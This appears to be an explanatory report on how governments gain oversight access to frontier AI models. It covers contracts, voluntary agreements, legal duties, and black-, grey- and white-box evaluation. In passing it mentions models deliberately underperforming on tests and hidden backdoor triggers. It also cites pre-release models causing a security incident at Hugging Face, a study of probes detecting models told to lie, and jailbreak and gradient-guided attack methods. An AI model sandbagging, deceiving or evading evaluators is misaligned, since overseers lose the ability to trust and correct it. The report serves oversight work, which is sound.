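# Government access to frontier AI models: how it differs from a vendor contract, and the duties it creates

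## Why governments seek access to AI models

Government access to frontier AI models means that a public authority can test the most capable AI systems, or see non-public information about them, for oversight. This differs from the more familiar vendor agreement, in which an agency pays to use a finished model much as a bank or a hospital does. As of December 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China, and the American states of California and New York all have some arrangement for oversight access. These arrangements differ considerably in how much officials see and whether the company can refuse.

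A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing. Frontier AI laws often set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, which a company can measure before anyone knows what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it is more closely related to the risk. The developer is the company that trains the model or substantially extends its abilities, rather than a firm that builds products on it.

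### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text and other data. It then trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. During this process, staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Before release, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

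Developers commonly use new models inside the company before releasing them, possibly for months, a stage known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, and distinguishes it from development because the system is already performing useful tasks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which includes any model that does privileged work in the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the model is also on sale. The wider definition seems better for oversight, because under the narrow one a model would no longer count as internally deployed once it was released, even though it might still be writing the code for its successor.

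Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's lines of code per engineer per day had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Its chart of that growth marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

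The internal version of a model often differs from the public product. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request and use for research where refusals would get in the way. Internal systems can also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. An internal system can therefore carry quite different risks from the public one, even when both are built from the same underlying model.

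### The information gap

Once a model is released, people outside the company produce evidence about it whether or not the developer cooperates. Users complain, academics test it, journalists report its failures and rivals analyze it. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them. They add that an authority needs some information to know what to ask for, but often can get that information only if it has the power to ask.

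The developer's lead over outsiders varies in length. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for about ten months. It judged that competition had since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that staff no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders did.

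In late 2026, by contrast, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they sold. Some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. The sources are anonymous and Mills does not measure the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. The gap between unreleased and public models seems to shrink when companies race to sell and grow when they hesitate to release. If so, governments that rely on public products will know least about frontier models when developers are most worried about them.

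AI models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the models' cyber capabilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not yet have applied to those tests.

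Governments can learn only part of what a model can do from its public release, because safeguards can hide its abilities. If a model declines to help someone break into a computer network, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and have learned to refuse. A customer sees the same refusal either way. The difference matters if someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards), steals the model, or works inside the company with a copy that wasn't trained to refuse. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do. They also need the version with safeguards, and preferably some knowledge of how those safeguards work, to check whether they hold.

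Brundage and colleagues expect public evidence to become less useful over time. Developers have begun to withhold details that would help criminals, including parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats. Systems made of several interacting models are harder to understand from their final output. A sufficiently capable model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, and an outsider who sees only the output would struggle to notice.

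Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing use could reveal a company's research strategy or push rivals to speed up their own work, and that a description of safeguards could help people evade them. They propose that developers publish summaries and share the sensitive details confidentially with regulators and trusted outsiders.

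A government that relies on a published outside evaluation may not see the evidence behind it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had unusually deep access and could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers, so readers have to take METR's word for a good deal. A regulator with its own access would not have to, but it would still find the evidence hard to interpret. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the researchers who saw it remained quite uncertain.

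There are other reasons to doubt how useful access is. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* against assuming that access before release is inherently better. Test results depend heavily on the software and tools around the model, and a high score does not guarantee success in a real operation. RUSI also worries that attention to closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters (the "weights"), distracts from models that anyone can download and from basic security failures such as weak authentication. These are reasons not to rely on one early test, but they do little to weaken the case for access itself, since the public has no better source of information on unreleased models.

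### Testing, documents and practices

"Access" covers three things a government may want, the most obvious being to test the model. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, but most government evaluations are tests of a model. How much testers can find depends on their level of access, which ranges from typing prompts and reading answers to examining and altering the model's internals.

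Governments need documents and reports from developers because some questions can't be answered by examining the model itself. Charnock and colleagues list what they think developers should disclose about their internal use of models, including the share of the company's internal computing that goes to those models, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. An obvious weakness of such reports is that the developer writes them. Kwon and Casper observe that the confidential summaries required under the California and New York laws come without the underlying test data or any independent way to check them.

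The third reason is to check the developer's practices, which is done through an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation can supply evidence to an audit but cannot replace one. If a developer claims to monitor every AI agent it runs internally, testing the model will not show whether it does, and a written report may only repeat the claim. An auditor would read the logs, interview the staff who handle alerts and perhaps try to evade the monitor. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole company.

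Other industries accept this kind of checking. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. AI auditing is much less mature. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the first. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a government with full legal powers would face that limit. An audit can also become outdated within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

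### Contract, voluntary agreement and legal duty

A government can get any of these things in one of three ways. Under a contract, it is a customer and gets what it pays for and manages to negotiate. That can in principle include oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter ones for health and defence. But a contract gives the government leverage only over companies that want its business, and usually only over the product on offer.

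In a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses to open its model or files to the government, often under a memorandum of understanding that no court would enforce. The choice may not be entirely free. RUSI notes that early-access status can help a company win government business, and that a company already in dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse.

When access is a legal duty, the developer must comply, and a statute defines what the authority may demand. The EU's AI Office, for instance, has published powers to request documents and evaluate models. However, RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may show more to a body that cannot punish it, though that body can do less about what it sees.

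In about eighteen months, the United States went from voluntary pledges to a legal reporting duty and back to voluntary arrangements. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which promised internal and external security testing before release. PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that pledges about particular systems covered only models more powerful overall than the existing frontier, so they did not apply to a company that only matched it. That October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry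 and national defence, to require developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Federal access then depended on developers' consent, mainly through testing agreements that began in 2024.

### How to describe an arrangement

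Six questions are enough to set any of these arrangements beside another. The repealed Biden duty makes a convenient first case.

1. What is the legal basis? The Biden duty rested on an old statute and a presidential order, so the next president could end it with a signature. A duty that a legislature has written into law is harder to remove.

2. What is the trigger? Here it was an amount of training computation. Elsewhere it may be a planned release, a dangerous capability or an accident. A trigger tied to release leaves internal models out.

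3. What does the authority see? Developers had to report on their training plans, their security and the results of their own safety tests. The duty did not give officials the model itself.

4. When does it see it? The duty covered planned and ongoing training, so information was due well before release. That is early by the standards of most later arrangements.

5. Who else learns of it? The reports went to the government, with no requirement to publish them. Other arrangements bring in allied governments, outside experts or the public, and each extra reader makes a developer more careful about what it hands over.

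6. What follows from a bad finding? Under the Biden duty, nothing automatic. The order required companies to report poor test results but gave officials no new power to stop a release.

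## What an ordinary contract lets a government customer see

An agency that buys a frontier model gets the right to send requests to a finished product and use the answers. American federal agencies get better legal terms than private buyers, and a new contract clause lets some of them run their own tests. But even these contracts give agencies no right to see an unreleased model and very little information about how the developer made the one they bought.

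### What the developers' terms allow

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, approved the services agreement under which OpenAI sells to federal agencies on April 30, 2026. The agreement treats OpenAI's models as commercial software and gives government bodies "only those rights as are granted to all other Customers and End Users", with adjustments where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business customers generally, and a 2025 version adapts them for agencies that order through GSA.

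Both companies make the customer follow a usage policy. Anthropic also requires customers, including those under the federal version of its terms, to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the product. The agency has no matching right to ask how Anthropic trained or tested the model, whereas in an oversight arrangement the government would question the company.

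OpenAI forbids reverse engineering, which it defines to include extracting the model or trying to discover its algorithms and underlying components. It also forbids customers from getting around usage limits or bypassing safety measures, which a tester would have to do to check whether safeguards hold. Anthropic also bans reverse engineering and copying the service. Both companies prohibit using their products to develop competing AI models, which could matter to a government laboratory training its own. OpenAI makes an exception for some classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute. Neither company's main terms forbid ordinary comparisons, so an agency can try several models on its own tasks before choosing one.

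Under both contracts, a customer may use the developer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under that contract. An official who learned something worrying from a confidential security report could not simply pass it to a regulator as evidence for a new rule, unless a law required the disclosure. Because federal agencies must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, both companies ask for notice before an agency releases their material, so that they have time to object.

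Customers get much stronger promises about their own data. OpenAI will not train models on it without the customer's agreement, and will delete it within thirty days of the contract ending, unless the law or the customer requires otherwise or the content broke the rules. Anthropic may not train on customer content either, and must destroy the customer's confidential information on request, apart from backups and anything it must keep by law. For its separately accredited government service, OpenAI also agrees to run the model and permanently store customer content only in the United States. These terms protect the government's secrets from the developer, but they give the government no information about the model.

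The customer can see some security evidence. OpenAI will provide its latest independent audit reports once a year on written request. Its *Security Measures* describe annual penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems, and a "SOC 2 Type II" audit, which checks whether security controls worked over a period of time. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports through an online compliance centre. Such an audit might establish that the company controls who can log in to its servers, but not whether the model running on them can design a pathogen.

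OpenAI's federal contract lets a customer inspect the company once a year, at the customer's expense, to confirm that it handles personal data as promised, but only where data protection law requires it. OpenAI can offer a summary of its audit reports instead if the law permits. Anthropic's main terms contain no audit right.

### Changes, withdrawal and liability

Developers change their models often, so a test of a purchased model can go out of date. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promised notice of any update that materially reduced what the service could do, and the customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI now needs a federal agency's consent before such a reduction takes effect, and it refunds agencies for unused services that it discontinues. Anthropic's general terms have no separate rule on withdrawing a model, but the company can end the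 whole agreement on thirty days' notice.

OpenAI warns that its government service may receive new features late or in limited form, because it must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. A security agency that relied on its purchase contract could end up studying a model that the public had already been using for weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic can offer customers previews before a full release, but each developer decides whether to do so, and previews come with fewer protections. OpenAI excludes preview services from its usual security measures and auditing, and accepts no liability for them. Under the federal terms, Anthropic limits its liability for previews to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less.

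For ordinary services, both companies generally cap liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude most indirect losses. An agency that paid $2 million in that period could usually recover no more than $2 million, however much damage a faulty answer caused. The federal versions add exceptions for fraud and for some deaths and injuries. Because a developer has so little at stake in most disputes, the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a weak reason to reveal a flaw.

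The closest thing to oversight in Anthropic's federal terms is a warranty about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and limitations. Anthropic warrants that it developed its services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with the relevant card, and that their overall security will not materially decrease. An agency can therefore hold Anthropic to its published description, but Anthropic decides what the description includes and the agency cannot check the evidence behind it.

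### What federal purchasing rules add

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells agencies to keep vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and to make sure they can keep testing and monitoring what they buy. These measures all help an agency manage its own use of AI.

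A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to collect documents when they buy a large language model. The vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way for users to report bad output, and a model, system or data card. An agency that needs more can ask about the model's training, its evaluations for bias and the controls placed around it.

This is more than the standard contracts offer, and answers about training could be quite informative. But OMB wrote the memorandum to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order against what he called "woke AI", so the memorandum is mainly concerned with whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. The order also told officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. An agency could follow the memorandum closely without learning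 whether a model can attack a power grid.

GSA has gone further with a clause for its own contracts. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised draft for comment in June. It issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that works as policy without a full rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that industry groups had asked for some of the changes in the final version.

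The GSA's AI contract clause lets the government test a purchased language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, using automated assessments, and suspend use at any time. The contractor must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its guardrails or degrades its performance. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. According to Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the clause also provides for notice of a model change, access to the successor model and testing by the buyer.

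If OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety measures conflicts with the clause giving the government a right to assess safety, the clause should prevail. The scope of that right is less clear. Running thousands of prompts through a product is plainly an automated assessment, but neither Will nor Wiley describes any duty to supply a version without safeguards. A contractor could reasonably argue that the government may test only what it bought.

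The clause also generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. It applies when the government buys a language model and government data passes through the model. A developer could therefore run a much stronger model on its own research for months without owing GSA any notice. The company that signs the contract may also be a reseller rather than the developer that trained the model. A reseller has to pass the duties down to the developer, and can report only what the developer tells it.

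### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The best-known dispute over a government AI contract concerned what the customer could do with the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military and intelligence work but would not allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

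Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Both positions have some merit. A democratic government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces operate, but "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators haven't considered what the technology makes possible.

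On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". Congress created that power to let the government exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on its systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon.

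Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and filed a separate challenge with the federal appeals court in Washington, because the government had relied on two different statutes. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's directive and the designation under one statute, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public stance. On April 8 the Washington court declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it sell to other agencies. Both rulings were provisional, and the dispute was legally separate from the export order that followed in June.

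The argument soon extended to purchasing policy. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's first draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA pulled back from that language in June.

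The Pentagon already had the model and wanted fewer restrictions on using it, so the dispute was not about oversight. A government can have unlimited permission to use a model and still understand little about it. If Anthropic had given in completely, officials would have learned nothing more about how it trained Claude, what its unreleased models could do or whether its safety tests were sound.

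Government lawyers told the court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Whether or not the accusation against Anthropic was fair, a buyer that can't inspect a model or control its updates has some reason to worry about this with any supplier. A licence for all lawful uses would not have removed the worry, because a supplier able to alter the model secretly could do so under any licence. The Pentagon would have needed technical control over updates, or a right to inspect them.

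### A worked comparison

Suppose a security agency hears that a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agency wants to find out before the model's release whether this is true, so it can warn the operators of vulnerable systems. It already buys the developer's public models on terms like OpenAI's, with the GSA clause added.

| What the agency needs | What its contract gives it | What is missing |
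|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | Released models, and previews if the developer offers them | A right to early access, or even to know that the model exists |
| A version that will attempt hacking tasks | The public version, with a right to run automated assessments | A version without safeguards, which a separate testing agreement may provide |
| Long tests with suitable software tools | Use within the contract's limits | Extra computing power and help from the developer's engineers |
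| The developer's own findings | A model card and security audit reports | Unpublished test results and the records behind them |
| Freedom to warn others | Ownership of the output from its own tests | Permission to use the developer's confidential information for oversight |
| A way to act on a bad result | The right to stop using the product | Power to delay the release or require stronger safeguards |

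The agency could start by testing its current model on programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds. A high score would be useful, since a stronger successor could probably find those flaws too. The agency could learn much less from a low score, since the model might have refused some tasks, reached a usage limit or needed better tools.

Even this modest test could cause trouble under the contract. Rewording prompts until the model stopped refusing would look a lot like bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI may suspend a service to stop a "Security Emergency", which it defines to include use that could reasonably create a security risk. Agencies that build applications on its accredited government service must also monitor those applications for misuse and tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse. A few thousand requests to break into software might well count as a spike.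 The GSA clause gives the agency a good argument that its testing is legitimate, but a dispute with the supplier would take time, and the agency wanted an answer before release.

The agency could try to buy the access it lacks. Anthropic's federal terms allow additional rights if both sides agree in writing, and a large customer might persuade a developer to include early testing in a deal. But if the developer has decided to keep the model for its own use, the agency has nothing to offer as a customer.

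## What an evaluator can find with more access, information and time

An oversight arrangement can give an evaluator more access to a model than a purchase does, information about how the developer built and tested it, and more time to study both. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access, information and time as separate dimensions, because a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

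### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which uses the model's weights to compute a long list of numbers called activations. The last layer produces a score, or "logit", for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The degrees of access differ mainly in how much of this process the evaluator can see.

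With black-box access, the evaluator writes inputs and sees outputs. It can run sets of test questions, try jailbreaks by hand, or use software that keeps rewording a prompt until the model fails. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that these methods tend to miss unusual failures because there are too many possible inputs to test. The methods also test the whole system at once, so if a request for help with a pathogen fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its reply. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

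Black-box access can still give an evaluator much more than a customer gets. For Charnock and colleagues, it includes a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch off the filters, copies saved at earlier stages of training, and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. An evaluator with all of this can often tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. They also note that the same test keeps working when the developer redesigns the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

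Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, most commonly token probabilities, which developers usually supply as logarithms ("log-probabilities"). An evaluator can then read off how likely a given answer was instead of asking the question many times and counting. The evaluator may also see some activations and the scores that safety filters give to each prompt and reply. Some evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better idea of what a thief could get from a stolen copy. Two agreements that both promised "grey-box access" could therefore differ on one of the most informative tests, so it would be better to list the allowed tests in the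 agreement.

White-box access gives an evaluator the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one of the numbers inside the model changed slightly. Software can use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful reply, instead of searching by trial and error. The evaluator can also alter activations while the model runs, or use interpretability tools to try to work out what the activations represent.

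| Access | What the evaluator receives | Tests it permits | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies, and sometimes the chain of thought and versions without safeguards | Test questions, jailbreaks, automated searches for bad prompts | What an unreleased model can do; replies that a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Grey-box | Also token probabilities, some activations, filter scores, and fine-tuning under Charnock and colleagues' definition | Searches guided by probabilities, better estimates of rare behaviour, training to reveal hidden abilities | Clues to the model's size and design; ways around its safeguards |
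| White-box | Also weights, all activations, gradients, and direct access to filters | Attacks guided by gradients, changes to internal states, interpretability | Potentially the weights themselves |

Every level of access carries some risk for developers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that outsiders can extract training data from a model through ordinary queries. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can infer details of the model's architecture. With activations and gradients, it might be able to reconstruct some of the weights without receiving a copy.

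Developers can reduce the danger. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator runs any analysis it likes on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues add temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and document rooms on the developer's premises. These measures protect fairly well against theft, but less well against the risk that an evaluator who works for several developers unintentionally carries know-how between them.

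Outsiders had not yet tried white-box evaluation on closed frontier models when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Some months later, developers began to give a few private evaluators employee-like access. Most of the evidence for the value of white-box evaluation comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

### Information and time

What Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access" includes access to the source code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. An evaluator who knows that the training data included a lot of virology can test the model more thoroughly on that subject. One who knows how the developer ran its tests can look for problems those tests missed.

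Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four groups: training data, the tools and settings the model runs with, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safeguards. They describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each. For internal evaluations, the minimal level is an assertion without supporting detail. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The substantial level adds methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the comprehensive level adds full reports and transcripts. Only the comprehensive level would let an evaluator discover that a reassuring result came from a badly designed test.

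Time limits how much an evaluator can do with its access and information. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run the tests it already has and find obvious problems, but it can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that broke. In 2025, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. But longer evaluations occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release, and the developer may change the model again before it goes on sale.

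Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels AL1 to AL3 to make such arrangements easier to compare. Each level includes everything in the one before. They propose the levels as interpretations of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and switchable filters | Grey-box, with token probabilities, fine-tuning and control over how the software picks tokens | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
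| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, assertions about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings for tools | Also the detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
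| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could already offer AL2, since existing technical and legal protections would cover most of the added risk. They based the levels largely on public accounts of the access developers had granted before. The levels therefore give governments useful terms for negotiation, but no estimate of how many more problems they would find at AL3 than at AL1.

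### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose that a model does something dangerous on average once in every 10,000 queries, and that the evaluator has black-box access. If *p* is the chance of failure on each query and the queries are independent, the chance of a clean result on all *n* queries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here *p*, the chance that a single query triggers the failure, is 0.0001. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the evaluator needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 queries. If the developer allows 1,000 queries a day for five days, *n* is 5,000 and P, the chance of seeing the failure, is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, so the evaluator would probably miss it.

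With 20 business days at the same daily limit, the chance rises to about 86%. Raising the limit to 6,000 queries a day would bring it to 95% in the original five days, so a government negotiating access should consider the query limit as well as the number of days.

The short test also could not rule out rare failures. If 5,000 queries produced no failures, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700. A product that failed once in 10,000 queries could pass that test and still fail a thousand times in a day of ten million queries.

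Grey-box access can shorten the work considerably if the evaluator knows which prompt and reply to worry about. The evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the bad reply and find a 1-in-10,000 chance without sampling 30,000 answers. This works less well if the model could word the bad reply in many ways.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that cause failures in real use. If a failure appears only after an unusual phrase that the test prompts do not include, *p* is zero for the test and no number of queries will help. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. They think evaluators would find a backdoor very hard to detect from outputs, even with the full training data, but easier to detect with white-box access.

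### Whether data or computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off in a paper dated November 25, 2026. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, which they call probes, on an audit task. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had ("data") and how many parameters ("compute"). They ran every combination 64 times.

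The researchers' first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and rewarded or penalised unfairness to different degrees so that the gaps would vary. Each probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters.

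Looking inside the classifiers barely improved the estimates. Giving the probe more parameters cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is an average of outputs, which an auditor can estimate well by collecting more of them. An authority that wanted to know whether a hiring model favoured men could reasonably accept black-box access in return for a large query allowance.

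The results were very different for detecting manipulation, where the developer cheats by giving the auditor the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probes between 1 and 1,400 queries per model. They measured success as the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

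Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had, because a plausible yes or no doesn't reveal which question produced it. The raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained information about the original case that later layers had lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

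The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the substituted answer came from a similar case on which the classifier was about equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder version without matching confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

For the third task, they trained probes to detect lies by four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are parameters in billions). Users asked the models whether simple factual statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probes were trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts and had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters. The table gives the average scores of the largest probes on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance.

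| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed a probe given no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Adding more layers after the first helped very little. More compute did not make up for missing access either, since a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. A regulator trying to detect this kind of lie could ask for the activations of a single layer, which would expose much less than the whole model.

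But the averages hide large differences between models. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, probes with 2,000 parameters scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could replace internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and token probabilities, the largest probes scored 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

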